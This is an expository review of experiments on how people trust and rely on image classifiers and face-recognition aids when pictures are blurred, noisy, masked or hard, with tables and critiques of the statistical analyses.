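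The public dataset includes the order in which each participant saw the pictures, so a researcher could check whether the 4-point drop in trust on unclear pictures shrank over the 160 trials. If it did, people may have started out believing that blur causes errors and gradually given up that belief. The published analysis averages over the trials, so it doesn't test this. Testing whether people learn a valid cue requires a classifier that is less accurate on poor pictures, as in some later experiments with noisy images.

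### Some unclear pictures were harder than others

The clear pictures with correct and incorrect labels were equally easy to recognise, with familiarity ratings of about 93 and 92. But the unclear pictures with correct labels were easier to recognise than those with incorrect labels, with average ratings of 41 and 30. Participants gave these ratings before seeing AlexNet's labels, so the labels can't have caused the difference.

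The rating is slightly doubtful. Ingram and colleagues meant it to measure how well people could identify what was in the picture, but some participants found the word "familiar" confusing. In a follow-up experiment, Ingram replaced it with a statement that the image was easy to label. Still, a difference of 11 points is large enough to matter, and Ingram and colleagues acknowledge that it may explain some of their results for trust and acceptance.

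The problem could have made the 29-point gap in acceptance either too narrow or too wide. If the incorrectly labelled pictures had been as recognisable as the correctly labelled ones, participants would probably have caught more errors, widening the gap. But if the correctly labelled pictures had been as hard to recognise as the incorrectly labelled ones, participants would probably have confirmed fewer of them, narrowing it. Either change would be unlikely to produce the 80-point gap seen on clear pictures, because both groups of unclear pictures were far harder to recognise than any clear group.

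The mismatch also means that participants had one weak clue to AlexNet's errors. Whether a picture was unclear did not predict those errors, but among the unclear pictures, AlexNet more often mislabelled the ones that people found hardest to recognise. Participants could in principle have been right to trust the labels on the least clear pictures a little less. This pattern may be an accident of how the researchers selected the pictures, so it is weak evidence that people and AlexNet find the same images difficult. It does show that "blurred or not" can be too crude a description of the cue, because people can also see how unclear a picture is.

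### Displays of the classifier's confidence

Each participant used four versions of the interface, with 40 pictures per version. One showed only the label. Another coloured the label red, yellow or green for low, medium or high confidence, with boundaries at 33% and 66%. A third gave the confidence score as a percentage, and the fourth showed a bar chart of AlexNet's five most probable labels.

The confidence displays did not significantly raise trust, although Ingram and colleagues expected them to, especially on unclear pictures. Average trust was 44.7 without confidence information and between 45.3 and 47.5 with it. Still, 93% of participants preferred one of the three versions with confidence information, and half of all participants chose the bar chart. Participants also spent about 3 seconds longer on each picture with the bar chart than with the label alone, which suggests that they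 were reading it.

The researchers offer several explanations. People may have found the formats hard to interpret, especially the bar charts. The task may have been easy enough that they had little use for information about the classifier's confidence. Or the classifier, which was wrong half the time, may have been too unreliable for any display to improve people's opinion of it. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025), an experiment modelled on this one, instead attributes the result to using AlexNet's raw probabilities, which can be a poor guide to whether a label is right.

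But average trust was the wrong thing to try to raise, because it was already within about 5 points of the classifier's real accuracy without any display. A good confidence display should also increase trust in correct labels and reduce it in incorrect ones, which could leave the average unchanged. A better test is whether the displays widened the gap in trust or acceptance between correct and incorrect labels, and the researchers found no sign that they did. The displays also didn't help people more on unclear pictures than on clear ones.

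This is more surprising if AlexNet had the sharp versions. Its confidence score would then have contained information that participants couldn't see, and they needed it most when the pictures were unclear. The paper doesn't report how well the score separated AlexNet's correct labels from its incorrect ones on these pictures. If the score was often high for incorrect labels, participants were right not to follow it. The dataset includes the score for every picture, so a researcher could check.

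A larger sample might have detected a small effect on trust. In the thesis, Ingram estimates that the experiment needed about 108 participants for a 95% chance of finding an effect of the size observed. But the largest difference between any two interfaces was less than 3 points on a 100-point scale, which would matter little in practice.

### Comparison with a baggage scanner

Ingram took the idea of using unclear pictures partly from Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013), in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*. As Ingram and colleagues describe the experiment, people used an automated scanner that searched luggage images for weapons. Their trust was highest in the block of trials where the scanner was obviously good, lowest where it was obviously poor, and in between where clutter made its performance hard to judge.

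In both experiments, people's trust moved towards the middle when they couldn't easily check the machine's answers. The scanner experiment compared whole blocks of trials, so its result concerns people's general opinion of the machine after a run of easy or difficult cases. The AlexNet experiment mixed clear and unclear pictures, and trust shifted in the same way from one picture to the next.

A third experiment, by Schwark and colleagues (2010) and cited by Ingram and colleagues, found that people were more likely to accept advice from an automated letter-detection aid when the task was harder. With AlexNet, by contrast, overall acceptance stayed level. Perhaps participants saw little reason to rely on a classifier they had seen fail on half of the clear pictures.

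Merritt and colleagues also found that people who generally trust machines more, as measured by a questionnaire, trusted the scanner more in the ambiguous block. Ingram and colleagues used the same kind of questionnaire and report a similar result. On unclear pictures, people's scores correlated with their trust at 0.14 for correct labels and 0.12 for incorrect ones, compared with 0.06 and 0.09 on clear pictures. People with higher scores also accepted slightly more of the correct labels (correlations of 0.15 on clear pictures and 0.10 on unclear ones) but no more of the incorrect ones. Ingram and colleagues take this as a sign that people who tend to trust machines can still be critical of their mistakes.

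That claim relies on weak correlations. Ingram and colleagues calculated them separately for each block, and their p-values match a calculation that treats each person's four blocks as four independent data points, giving 296 in all. With one data point for each of the 74 people, none of these correlations would pass the usual 5% threshold. They also don't report testing whether the correlations were stronger on unclear pictures than on clear ones. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a trust questionnaire could identify the people who will struggle with poor images.

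### The follow-up with heat maps

Ingram then tried to fix two possible weaknesses of the first experiment. The classifier may have been wrong too often, and its confidence score may have revealed too little about how it reached its answers. The follow-up used 240 new photographs and another neural network, SqueezeNet, which classified 90% of the pictures correctly in half of the blocks and 60% in the others. It had no blurred condition. Ingram had hoped for about as many participants as before, but the pandemic limited the number to 49.

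Some versions of the interface showed a heat map as well as confidence scores. The heat map coloured the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the label, so a user could see, for instance, whether the classifier had responded to the animal or to the grass behind it.

| Average trust (0–100) | Blocks with 90% correct labels | Blocks with 60% correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| After a correct label | 75.7 | 62.5 |
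| After an incorrect label | 57.2 | 43.2 |

Participants trusted the classifier 13 or 14 points more in the reliable blocks, whether or not the current label was right. According to Ingram, the instructions explained the displays but not how accurate the classifier would be. So people apparently noticed a difference in accuracy within a block of 30 pictures, at least when they could usually see which labels were wrong. This concerns their overall trust. Nobody has shown from this experiment that they could track the classifier's accuracy separately for clear and blurred pictures, which they would need to do to use image quality as a cue.

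The displays again made no significant difference to trust, which averaged between 63 and 65 with every interface. In the 60% blocks, trust seemed to be higher with both the confidence score and the heat map than with neither (an average of 57 rather than 52), and Ingram suggests that a larger sample might confirm this. The higher average was closer to the classifier's real accuracy, but trust rose by 6 points after incorrect labels and only 4 points after correct ones, so people became no better at telling correct labels from incorrect ones.

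The heat map did make participants feel that they understood the classifier better. The effect was largest for incorrect labels in the reliable blocks, where average ratings of understanding rose from 36 with no display to 45 with the heat map alone. Ingram calls this perceived understanding, since the experiment didn't test whether participants could explain or predict what the classifier did. The heat map may have shown them only whether the classifier had found the right object, and Ingram thinks a simple box around the object could do that just as well.

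A heat map on a blurred photograph could show a user where the classifier had detected something, but the user would still have to decide whether the blurred shape in the coloured area was a fox.

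## Experiments with noisy images and an AI adviser

In the AlexNet experiment, blur did not indicate which labels were wrong, and participants never learned the right answers. In experiments by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, the classifiers made more mistakes on noisier images, and participants saw the correct answer after each image. Participants could therefore have learned to be warier of the classifier when an image was noisy. Yet they changed their answers after its advice more often on noisy images, and overall the advice made them more accurate.

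### Sixteen categories and eight levels of noise

In 2022, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people to sort 256 photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle, oven and truck (*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*). The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train and test classifiers.

The researchers degraded the photographs with phase noise. Any picture is a sum of patterns of light and dark stripes of many widths and directions. A pattern's phase is the position of its stripes, and edges appear where the stripes of many patterns line up. Phase noise shifts each pattern by a random angle between −*ω* and +*ω* degrees, so the edges dissolve into a cloudy texture. Ordinary blur, by contrast, removes fine detail but leaves large shapes in place. The experiment used 32 photographs at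 each of eight values of *ω*: 0, 80, 95, 110, 125, 140, 155 and 170.

People were nearly always right on undamaged photographs and close to chance (about 6% with 16 categories) at the highest noise level. In between, either people or classifiers could be more accurate, depending on the amount of noise. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five kinds of classifier label 1,200 photographs, each at four noise levels. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, reanalysed those answers for classifiers trained once on the noisy images. People beat the classifiers at noise level *ω* = 80, but most of the classifiers beat people at *ω* = 125.

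The adviser in the experiments was VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014. The researchers made three versions of it by varying how long they trained it on noisy images. Overall, version A was less accurate than people, B was about as accurate, and C was more accurate. Each participant worked with one version and had to learn from experience how accurate it was.

The advice appeared as a grid of the 16 categories in shades of green. One dark square meant that the classifier was confident in that category, and several pale squares meant that its confidence was split among them. Participants chose a category and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The screen then highlighted the correct category in blue and any wrong choice in red.

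The same laboratory varied the timing of the advice in a second 2022 study and hid the classifier's confidence from some participants in 2023.

| Experiment | People | Images each | When the advice appeared | Classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first study | 132 | 256 | With the image, on 192 of the 256 | Shown |
| 2022, second study | 60 | 256 | With the image, on 192 of the 256 | Shown |
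| 2022, second study | 75 | 192 | After the person's own answer | Shown |
| 2023 | 135 | 192 | After the person's own answer | Shown to 66, hidden from 69 |

The letters A, B and C don't always refer to the same classifiers. In the second 2022 study, A was trained on a tenth of the noisy images, B on all of them once, and C on all of them ten times. In 2023, A was trained on no noisy images, B on a tenth of them, and C again on all of them ten times.

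### What the advice did for accuracy

People did better with advice than without it, whichever version they had. The improvement was largest at intermediate noise, presumably because people needed little help with clear photographs and the classifiers' advice was of little use on the noisiest ones. In the second 2022 study, people who saw the advice together with the image averaged 57% correct with version A, 62% with B and 68% with C. Those who first gave their own answer averaged 56%, 61% and 65%, so the timing of the advice made little difference.

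The result for version A is the best evidence that people could judge when to trust the classifier. Version A was less accurate than the people it advised, yet people using it were more accurate than either they or the classifier were alone. They must have accepted its advice mainly where it was better than their own answer. With versions B and C, people were about as accurate as the classifier, which they could have achieved by copying all its answers.

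### Inferring reliance that nobody can see

When the advice appeared alongside the image, the second 2022 study estimated what each person would have answered alone, to distinguish relying on the advice from simply agreeing with it. Everyone saw the same 256 images, some with advice and some without, so the researchers could learn how hard each image was from the people who saw it without advice.

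Their model starts with the unaided answers. It gives each person a skill level *a* and each image a difficulty *d*, plus a number *s* for how sharply the image separates skilled people from unskilled ones. The person's chance *θ* of being right alone then follows from

$$\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = s\,a - d.$$

If the person is wrong, the model assumes that they are equally likely to choose any of the other 15 categories.

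The model then predicts how confident the person would have been. It adds random error to *θ* and compares the result with two cut-offs to get a low, medium or high rating. The cut-offs and the amount of error vary from person to person, because some people rate themselves more generously or more erratically than others.

The last step brings in the advice. The model assumes that a person whose private answer matches the classifier's keeps it. If the two differ, the person switches to the classifier's answer with probability *α*, which is the model's measure of reliance. When the classifier is right, the chance that the person's final answer is also right is therefore

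$$\theta + (1-\theta)\,\alpha.$$

Suppose people correctly identify a blurry-looking bear 40% of the time on their own and 70% of the time when the classifier correctly says "bear". Then 0.4 + 0.6*α* = 0.7, so *α* is 0.5. They agree with the classifier 70% of the time but follow it in only half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

The model estimates a separate *α* for each combination of the person's confidence (three levels), the classifier's confidence (four levels) and the classifier's version. People were most likely to follow the classifier when their own confidence was low and the classifier's was high. They also followed the more accurate versions more often, so they weren't using a simple rule such as "accept any confident answer".

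Two of the model's assumptions could distort these estimates. The model treats people's mistakes as spread evenly over 15 categories, although a noisy cat looks more like a dog than a truck. If the classifier makes the same mistake as a person, the model may count the shared error as reliance. Because "medium" ratings were scarce, the researchers also required *α* to move in one direction as a person's confidence increased, so part of that pattern was built in. The experiment in which people answered before seeing advice needed neither assumption, because the researchers could count how often people switched after a disagreement. They found the same general pattern.

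### How close people came to the best policy

To judge people's choices, the researchers searched for the policy that would have produced the most right answers, given people's skill and confidence before the advice. For every combination of confidence ratings, the best policy was either always to follow the classifier or never to follow it. People's average policy ranked above 97% of randomly generated policies for version A, 87% for B and 92% for C.

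These ranks are impressive, but they don't measure how many right answers people lost. Random policies follow the classifier at a random rate in each situation, so few come near the best result, and someone could outrank most of them while still falling well short of it. But the best policy was chosen with hindsight, while participants had to learn how good their classifier was as they went.

The first 2022 study used a much stricter standard, the score of someone who always knows whether to believe their own answer or the classifier's. An image counted as right if either answer would have been right. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues report that participants came close to this limit with all three versions. They also conclude that participants showed no automation bias (a tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily), because participants' accuracy differed from what they would have achieved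 by always following the classifier.

That is convincing for version A. With B and C, people's accuracy was close to the classifier's, so the overall scores can't show how often they copied it. A breakdown by confidence helps somewhat, because when people were unsure, they were far more accurate than the classifier on the same images. However, they rated their confidence with the advice already on the screen. Someone who saw a dog and read "oven" might have pressed "low" because of the disagreement, which would fill the low-confidence group with the classifier's mistakes.

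The researchers suggest that people did well because they are experts at recognising everyday objects, had to think about their own confidence, and received feedback after every image. Many users of real classifiers have none of these advantages.

### Hiding the classifier's confidence

In 2023, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, compared people who saw the full green grid with people who saw only the classifier's top answer, always in the same shade. Everyone gave their own answer first. The effect of showing confidence depended on the classifier:

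| Classifier version in 2023 | Odds that the final answer was right | Odds of switching after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| A (well below people) | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| B (about equal to people) | No significant change | 41% higher |
| C (better than people) | 14% higher | 30% lower |

The effects on accuracy were small. Someone who would otherwise have been right 60% of the time would be right about 54% of the time with version A and about 63% with version C. The effects on switching were larger. A 20% chance of switching would become about 28% with A and 15% with C.

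Showing the classifier's confidence therefore made people follow the worst classifier more and the best one less. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues think this is because version A's confidence matched its accuracy least well. It had never been trained on noisy images, and a dark green square could easily be wrong. Version C's confidence was more informative, so people who were already sure of their own answer could see when its advice was weak and ignore it. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because version A was also the least accurate.

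The full grid also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which the simpler display left out. Someone hesitating between "cat" and "dog" might have found a pale green square on "dog" useful even if the classifier's top answer was "bear". The experiment therefore tested the effects of showing confidence and showing alternative answers together. Each combination of display and classifier had only 20 to 24 people, so a few unusually skilled or trusting participants could have affected the comparison.

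### Did people respond to the noise or to their own uncertainty?

A person looking at a noisy image might discount the classifier's advice because they expect the classifier to struggle, or accept it because they can't see what the image shows. In the 2023 experiment, people switched their answers more often as noise increased, and less often when they had been confident in their first answer. This suggests their doubts about themselves outweighed any doubts about the classifier.

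But people could switch more often on noisy images even if they were no more willing to accept the advice, because people and classifiers disagree more often on poor images. Suppose someone switches to the classifier's answer in half of all disagreements, however noisy the image. If they disagree with the classifier on 10% of clear images and 80% of noisy ones, they will switch on 5% of the clear images and 40% of the noisy ones.

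The model of hidden reliance avoids this problem, since *α* applies only to disagreements. However, it has no separate term for noise. Reliance in the model depends only on the person's confidence, the classifier's confidence and the version, so noise can affect reliance only by changing one of these. The model can show that people's own confidence mattered, but not whether they also treated the noise as a warning.

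The experiments that asked people for a first answer recorded the data needed for a better test. A researcher could look only at cases where the person and the classifier disagreed, hold the person's first confidence rating and the classifier's confidence constant, and check whether people's rate of switching still changed with noise. If people switched less often on noisier images, that would be good evidence that they saw noise as a reason to doubt the classifier. If they switched more often, the result would be harder to interpret, because a scale with three ratings is crude and a "low" on a very noisy image may reflect more doubt than a "low" on a fairly clear one. The 69 people who never saw the classifier's confidence would be the most useful group, because they had no green shading to show them when the advice was weak.

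The distinction matters because a person's uncertainty isn't always a good guide to the classifier's. The second 2022 study compared people's confidence before they saw any advice with the classifier's, setting the boundaries so that "low", "medium" and "high" were about as common for the classifier as for people. Among images that people were unsure about, version C was highly confident on 14% at noise levels up to 110 and 36% at higher levels. On the noisiest images, version A's confidence was unrelated to people's. It was high on 42% of the images that people were unsure about and 41% of those they were sure about. On very noisy images, users would therefore have learned more from the classifier's confidence than they could have guessed from their own, provided that the classifier's confidence was well matched to its accuracy.

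### Algorithms that are no worse on hard cases

Psychologists at the University of New South Wales ran three experiments that better separate the two explanations. Their algorithm was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard images, so an image's difficulty did not predict the algorithm's errors. They told participants this in two of the experiments. Anyone who relied on the algorithm more for hard images must have been responding to the limits of their own ability.

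In the first experiment, 55 students judged whether mammograms showed cancer, and another 32 judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting. The algorithm's recommendation appeared automatically on some images. On easy images, people averaged about 90% correct and the recommendations hardly changed their accuracy, so they evidently ignored most of the bad ones. On hard images, the recommendations raised accuracy by 13 points for mammograms and 4 points for dots.

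The next experiment used only the dots, and its 162 participants had to press a key and wait one second to get a recommendation. They asked for one on 8% of easy trials. On hard trials, people who had practised only on easy dots asked 30% of the time, compared with 40% for those who had also practised on hard ones. The second group had scored only 53% on the hard dots in practice, barely better than chance. Doing so badly seems to have made them more willing to ask for help.

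Although participants sought the algorithm's advice selectively, they didn't seek it often enough. A person who used the algorithm on every hard trial would have scored about 70%, but participants averaged 61%. In the last experiment, the psychologists told half of the 65 participants that using the algorithm on all the hard images would give them 70%. These people asked for it on 56% of hard trials, compared with 47% for the rest, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some participants said they wanted to compete with the algorithm, and others may have wanted to improve or to avoid the wait.

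Relying on an aid in hard cases also exposes people to bad advice, as *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. Students in Taiwan had to sort shapes into "circle" and "ellipse" as quickly as possible. Shapes near the boundary between the two were difficult. One computer aid gave the right answer 82% of the time and another only 50%, and each had its own cartoon face so students could tell them apart.

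When each aid had its own session, the reliable one raised accuracy on difficult shapes by only about 1 point over no aid, and it gave no benefit on easy ones. Whether each piece of advice was right mattered more. Across the two aids, people were 8 points more accurate after right advice than after wrong advice on difficult shapes, and 4 points more accurate on easy ones. The true gap was probably wider, because Zhang and colleagues excluded four of their 36 participants for scoring below 50% on difficult shapes when the reliable aid was wrong. They took these low scores as a sign of inattention, but over-reliance on the aid could also have caused them.

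In a second experiment, the aids alternated at random. The paper's discussion says that reliability then had no significant effect on accuracy or speed, but its own results contradict this. On difficult shapes, people were clearly more accurate with the reliable aid than with the unreliable one or none. However, they no longer used the advice more efficiently on difficult shapes than on easy ones, according to a measure based on response times. Mixing the aids may have made it harder to keep track of which one to trust, but people still benefited from the better one.

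### When relying more on harder images is right

As in the example with 200 photographs, it can be right to rely more on a classifier when images are poor, even though it makes more mistakes on them, if people's accuracy has fallen below the classifier's. Most of the classifiers that Yáñez and colleagues studied met this condition at *ω* = 125 but not at *ω* = 80, so someone using only the noise level to choose between person and machine should usually have switched to the machine somewhere between those levels. The point at which a classifier became more accurate than people depended on its training. A classifier that wasn't trained on the relevant kind of damage may lose accuracy faster than people do, and relying on it more for poor images would then be harmful. Users therefore need either feedback like the Irvine participants received or test results for their own classifier.

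Even above the crossing point, a person shouldn't always defer to the classifier. Steyvers and colleagues found that people and classifiers tended to fail on different images, and they used a statistical model to combine the two sets of answers. The table shows the combined accuracy, averaged over five classifiers, with and without each side's confidence included.

| Noise level (*ω*) | Both confidence ratings used | Without the person's | Without the classifier's |
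|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 93.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| 95 | 90.6% | 90.2% | 88.3% |
| 110 | 85.0% | 84.4% | 82.3% |
| 125 | 74.8% | 73.8% | 70.1% |

Including the classifier's confidence added about 2 points at the lowest noise level and nearly 5 at the highest. Including the person's confidence added 1 point or less at every level. This comparison favours the classifiers, because they gave a probability for each of the 16 categories while people gave a single rating. Yáñez and colleagues combined the answers in a simpler way and found that leaving out confidence did not worsen the results on these images. Both analyses found that adding a person could improve on the results of machines that were individually better than the person. A formula combined the answers in both analyses, and people who weigh the advice themselves may not gain as much.

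When a person and a classifier see the same image, their agreement can also look more reassuring than it is. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that advice is valuable only for what it adds to the information a person already has, and that people may treat advice as independent when it rests on the same evidence. If noise makes a bear look like a dog to both the person and the classifier, the classifier's "dog" adds little support to the person's guess. If the person becomes more certain anyway, none of the measures of switching would detect the mistake, because the person's answer stays the same.

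## Matching faces that are masked or hard to tell apart

Comparing strangers' faces is harder than recognising everyday objects. People get between 10% and 30% of pairs wrong in standard tests, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024). Feedback is also rarer than in the Irvine experiments, since a passport officer who lets an impostor through may never find out.

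### Masks and an algorithm that answered at random

In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) used face masks to make face matching harder. In their first study, 150 people each judged 12 pairs of faces. One group saw unmasked faces and no advice. A second group saw the same pairs with a label, either "SAME PERSON" in green or "DIFFERENT PEOPLE" in orange. A third group also saw the labels, but a grey digital mask covered the lower part of the right-hand face. Everyone answered on a seven-point scale from absolute certainty that the people were different, through "I am not sure", to absolute certainty that they were the same.

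Participants believed that a face recognition algorithm had chosen the labels, but the researchers had assigned them at random. Half of the participants in each labelled group saw a given pair marked "same" and the other half saw it marked "different". Any difference between the two halves' answers must therefore come from the label or from chance. The labels were right half the time, with or without masks, so masks did not predict which labels were wrong. Blur did not predict the classifier's errors in the AlexNet experiment either.

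The task came from an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin's *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020). Some of the 376 volunteers in it thought the labels came from a computer, and others thought they came from a person. The volunteers said they trusted people less, but the labels influenced them about equally in both cases.

### Sensitivity and criterion

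Both studies use signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell faces apart from how ready they are to say "same". In this theory, each pair gives the viewer an impression of similarity, and the viewer says "same" when this impression is stronger than a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impression from same-person pairs and the average impression from different-person pairs, measured in standard deviations. Someone who can't tell the two kinds of pair apart has a *d′* of 0.

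The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold. It is 0 when the threshold lies halfway between the two averages, positive when the person needs more convincing before saying "same", and negative when they say "same" readily. If *H* is the share of same-person pairs that people call "same" and *F* is the share of different-person pairs that they call "same", then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

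Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Barragan and colleagues counted an answer as "same" if the person was at least somewhat certain of it, and counted "not sure" as "different".

| Faces | Label | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
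| Unmasked | "Different" | 75% | 16% | 1.66 | 0.15 |
| Unmasked | "Same" | 82% | 21% | 1.74 | −0.06 |
| Masked | "Different" | 52% | 13% | 1.19 | 0.55 |
| Masked | "Same" | 59% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

For masked faces labelled "same", *H* is 0.59 and *F* is 0.33, which convert to 0.23 and −0.44. Then

$$d' = 0.23 - (-0.44) = 0.67, \qquad c = -\frac{0.23 + (-0.44)}{2} \approx 0.10.$$

The criterion shift is the difference between the values of *c* under the two labels. It was 0.21 for unmasked faces (0.15 − (−0.06)) and 0.45 for masked ones (0.55 − 0.10), so the labels moved people's thresholds more than twice as far when the faces were masked.

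Masks increased the label's influence mostly on pairs that showed different people. With masks, changing the label from "different" to "same" raised the share of these pairs that people wrongly called "same" from 13% to 33%. Without masks, the share rose from 16% to 21%, and the difference between the two rises was statistically significant. The label's effect on same-person pairs was 7 points with or without masks.

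Accuracy fell from about 80% without masks to between 63% and 70% with them, but confidence did not fall. Barragan and colleagues measured confidence as the average distance of people's answers from "not sure", on a scale from 0 to 3, and it was 1.88 in both groups. People evidently didn't notice how much the masks reduced their accuracy, much as with low-resolution faces.

Nobody in the study judged masked faces without a label, so we can't tell whether the labels made people less accurate on those faces.

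### Why labels had more influence on masked faces

A larger criterion shift could mean that people trusted the algorithm more. It could also mean that they trusted it as much as before but had less evidence of their own to set against it. Barragan and colleagues describe the shift as a cognitive bias, but some shift is sensible for anyone who thinks the advice is better than a coin toss. If a person believes that the label is right with probability *p*, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with how alike the faces look, the best criterion shift is

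$$\frac{2}{d'}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Because *d′* is in the denominator, someone who can see less should shift further, even if their opinion of the algorithm stays the same. We can also solve the formula for *p* to find the value that would justify the shifts people made. Without masks, the average *d′* was 1.70 and the shift was 0.21, which gives a *p* of about 54%. With masks, the average *d′* was 0.93 and the shift was 0.45, which gives about 55%.

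So people gave the labels about the same small weight in both conditions. The calculation is rough, since it treats each group as one person and the values of *d′* and *c* have wide margins of error. Still, it suggests that masks made people's own view of the faces less informative without making them trust the labels more. It also gives no sign that the masks made people doubt the algorithm, which would have lowered the implied value of *p*.

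Barragan and colleagues cite tests in which real algorithms had error rates of only 1–3% on masked faces, and in which masks increased false non-matches but not false matches. When someone is wearing a mask, a reviewer therefore has more reason to doubt an answer of "different people" than one of "same person", as with damaged pictures and a fixed threshold. But people who are right less than 70% of the time would usually do best to accept either answer from an algorithm that accurate.

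### Telling people how accurate the algorithm is

In their second study, Barragan and colleagues told 172 people that the algorithm was right 95% of the time and 162 people that it was right 65% of the time, and displayed the figure beside every pair of faces. Both figures were false, since the labels were again random. All the faces were masked except in a control group.

The criterion shift was 0.25 in the 95% group and 0.16 in the 65% group, compared with 0.45 for masked faces in the first study. Barragan and colleagues report a significantly smaller shift than in the first study only for the 65% group. They conclude that knowing about the algorithm's errors reduces its influence. But the second study had no group that saw masked faces and labels without an accuracy figure, so the conclusion depends on comparing two studies with different participants. The second study also excluded anyone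 who couldn't repeat the accuracy figure they were given, which may have left a more attentive group.

Accuracy was between 67% and 70% in both groups, whatever the label. This is not evidence against stating the figure. Random labels help about as often as they hurt, so the mistakes people avoid by ignoring wrong labels are roughly offset by the extra mistakes they make by ignoring right ones.

The shifts look small given the accuracy figures people had been told. For someone with a *d′* of about 1 who believed the labels were right 95% of the time, the best shift would be 5.9, which means accepting nearly every label. The actual shift of 0.25 implies a *p* of about 53%. For the 65% group, the best shift would be about 1.3, and the actual shift implies a *p* of about 52%. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards how accurate the algorithm had been, people mostly gave answers close to the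 figure they had been told.

They may have repeated the figure without acting on it because the labels so often contradicted what they saw. At the start, 69% of these participants said they would trust an algorithm to identify a person. After 12 pairs without feedback, that share fell to 53% in the 95% group and 45% in the 65% group. Their loss of trust was justified because the labels were random, though nobody had told them so.

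Experiments with more realistic advice have found little benefit from stating accuracy. In Kokje, Lermer and colleagues' *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), 94 people, mostly students, worked with real face recognition software that was right on about 93% of pairs. Each person saw its advice in separate blocks of pairs, with the system described as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Their performance didn't differ significantly between the three descriptions. This study tests the effect of stating accuracy better than the mask studies do, because the same people saw all three. However, the faces were clear and fairly easy to match.

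### Hard pairs and bad machines

A person who can't tell whether two faces match also can't easily tell whether a machine is matching them correctly. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) tested this with 320 people, who each compared 30 pairs of faces from either a normal set or a hard set. Most participants answered, saw a machine's suggestion with its similarity score, and could then change their answer. The machine was right 95% of the time for some of them, and 50% or 5% of the time for others.

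| Pairs | Machine's accuracy | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 71% | 80% |
| Normal | 50% | 69% | 66% |
| Normal | 5% | 64% | 61% |
| Hard | 95% | 58% | 65% |
| Hard | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| Hard | 5% | 54% | 38% |

People followed bad advice more and benefited less from good advice on hard pairs. The machine that was nearly always wrong lowered people's accuracy only slightly on normal pairs, but by 16 points on hard ones. People lost a net 5% of their right answers on normal pairs and 30% on hard pairs. The good machine led people to correct a net 31% of their mistakes on normal pairs but only 17% on hard ones.

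People who had compared hard pairs also seem not to have noticed how bad the advice was. In a questionnaire at the end, they rated all three machines about equally useful, while people who had compared normal pairs rated the accurate machine as more useful than the inaccurate ones. One of the six questions asked whether the machine had helped when images were blurry or of low quality, but the paper reports only the average over all six.

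Each row in the table represents only 20 people, whose scores varied widely, so each average has a standard error of about 5 points. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues tested the differences in usefulness ratings for statistical significance, but not the changes in accuracy. The 16-point fall is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

The researchers selected the hard pairs using ratings from a preliminary study, without degrading the pictures. Three people had rated each of 540 pairs, and the hard set came from pairs whose average rating was at or very near "Not sure". The researchers then picked the hardest same-person pairs by eye. The normal set came from pairs that were only slightly less doubtful. A pair could be hard because of age, pose, expression or lighting, or because the person looked different that day, so the result may not apply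 to blurred pictures.

In both sets, 24 of the 30 pairs showed the same person. Someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 80%, as high as the best group in the table. On most pairs, the 5% machine must therefore have labelled two pictures of one person as different people. The experiment shows that such advice can lead people to reject a correct match, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept a false one.

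The machine's mistakes were also unusually convincing. To produce a wrong answer, the researchers subtracted the real similarity score from 1, so a score of 0.9 and a "Yes" became a score of 0.1 and a "No". If the real score had strongly favored the right answer, the new score favored the wrong one just as strongly. Kokje and colleagues found that their software's real mistakes mostly had scores near its cut-off, where a careful user might have expected errors.

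Although nobody would knowingly use a system that was wrong 95% of the time, even a good system makes some errors, and the experiment suggests that people are least able to catch them on difficult faces. Asking people to answer first, which designers often suggest to guard against over-reliance, was not enough to prevent this.

### The cost of ignoring good advice

People also lose accuracy by rejecting correct advice, and with an accurate system they can lose more this way than by following wrong advice. Carragher and Hancock (2022) measured both in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. In five experiments, people judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with a system's answer on the screen. The researchers based the answers on real software, but it had made no mistakes on these pairs, so they added some. In most of the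 experiments, they did this by reversing the software's answer on the pairs closest to its threshold.

| System | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stated | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy stated, similarity scores shown | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
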